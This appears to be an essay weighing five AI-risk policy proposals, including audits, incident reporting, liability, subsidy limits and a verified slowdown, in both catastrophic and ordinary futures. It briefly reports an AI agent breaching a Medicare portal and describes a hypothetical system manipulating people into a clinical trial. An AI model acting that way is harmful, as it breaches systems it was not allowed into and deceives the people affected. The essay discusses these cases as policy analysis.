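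### Five proposals in both futures

Many precautions against catastrophe also prevent ordinary harms. If preventing those harms is worth b, the threshold falls to (c − b) / (r × L). When b is at least as large as c, the precaution is worth taking even for someone whose p(doom) is zero. The five proposals differ mainly in how close b comes to c.

| Proposal | If advanced AI arrives soon | If it doesn't |
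|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | May catch a dangerous model before release, if auditors can see it and delay it | Cost companies some time and money, but find ordinary security flaws |
| Mandatory incident reports | Give governments early warning, unless the first serious incident is the catastrophe | Help regulators deal with break-ins and fraud, at little cost |
| Liability | Makes companies careful about harms they could pay for, but not about ones that would bankrupt them or kill everyone | Compensates victims and rewards careful companies |
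| Limits on public subsidy | Slow development only a little, because most of the money is private | Save taxpayers and electricity customers money |
| Verified international slowdown | Gives everyone time to make AI safer, if the main countries comply | Delays useful products, and leaves behind a monitoring system that governments could misuse |

Audits are the closest to happening. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the five elements of his proposed law as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws. Zvi also reports, in *AI #197*, that OpenAI has agreed to let in at least some embedded evaluators. Both companies could withdraw their promises, which is the main reason to make audits compulsory. An auditor that the company chooses and that can't delay a release would remove very little of the danger.

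Of the five, incident reporting probably achieves the most for the effort it requires. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law, says voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and wants compulsory ones, backed by the power to investigate. The July attack supports his view, since OpenAI learned of it from the victim. The case for reporting also doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is coming. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme mainly for older people. Korman treats the breach as a mundane danger that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes worse. Someone who agrees with Korman has as much reason as Hubinger to want regulators to be told about future breaches.

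Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, but it works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the harm done, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become a disaster. Its example is a system that runs a clinical trial and, when it can't recruit enough participants honestly, manipulates people into taking part.

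If an agent did $10 million of damage and a court found that it had run a one in 10,000 risk of doing $1 trillion, the company would owe another $100 million. That would give companies a strong reason to prevent near misses. But the court would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that didn't happen, and its estimate could be as uncertain as anyone's p(doom). A legislature could avoid some of this guesswork by setting the extra payment in advance as a multiple of the actual damage.

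Unlike the other proposals, limits on subsidy may save money. If a state stops exempting data centres from sales tax and the only effect is to save public money, c is negative and even a committed sceptic should support the change. The limits would have a cost if the subsidy had paid for something useful, such as computers for university researchers, or if the data centres moved away and took their property tax with them. Boosters would add that subsidies help America stay ahead of China.

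Risk advocates and campaigners against data centres could both vote for these limits, but they rarely work together. When wennerberg asked about this at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalyptic scenarios a science-fiction storyline that hypes the companies' products.

A verified slowdown could reduce the danger most, but it costs the most. If it costs 3 on the earlier scale and halves the risk, the threshold is 3 / 50, or 6%, barely higher than for the much cheaper precaution in the first example. If it has only a one-in-five chance of holding, and costs the same whether or not it holds, it reduces the risk by a tenth on average and the threshold rises to 30%. A person with a p(doom) of 25% should then reject it. If its chance of holding rises to one in four, the threshold falls to 24% and the same person should support it.

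Compliance currently looks unlikely. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* links to a report that China rejected Amodei's call to slow down. In *We Did Warn You*, a satire with a factual opening, the blogger therandomarchivist cites an October Washington Post report that found little evidence of an industry-wide slowdown after executives' earlier appeals. The same opening reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

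Any such limit needs a measure that an inspector can check. OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which is how badly a model predicts text before the company trains it for particular tasks. Falling perplexity would show progress, but companies would have to agree on which text to use and let outsiders run the test.

### What Pinker and Alexander both accept

Pinker and Alexander disagree about how capable AI will become, but they agree on some policy. In Robbins's summary, both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Alexander's opposition to a ban is conditional, since Robbins also says he foresees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. Partly out of politeness, Pinker told Alexander in September that they "agree on almost everything".

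Of the five proposals, liability has the strongest evidence of support from both Pinker and Alexander. Robbins lists liability and payment for harm among Pinker's safeguards. Alexander supported SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required outside audits and incident reports, and let the state sue developers whose models caused serious harm. Pinker could accept audits and incident reports without changing his mind about doom, since they also help against ordinary accidents, but that doesn't mean he has endorsed them.

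They disagree most about the slowdown. Alexander supports a global pause, although he doubts it will happen. Zvi's preferred plan, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, requires technology for verifying a pause, among other things. He also wants limits on computing power, according to Robbins. Pinker thinks people already have some protection because the machines depend on chips and electricity that people supply. For someone who considers most doom scenarios preposterous, a pause has large drawbacks and few ordinary benefits to offset them. Liability would be worth having even if Pinker were right about everything else.
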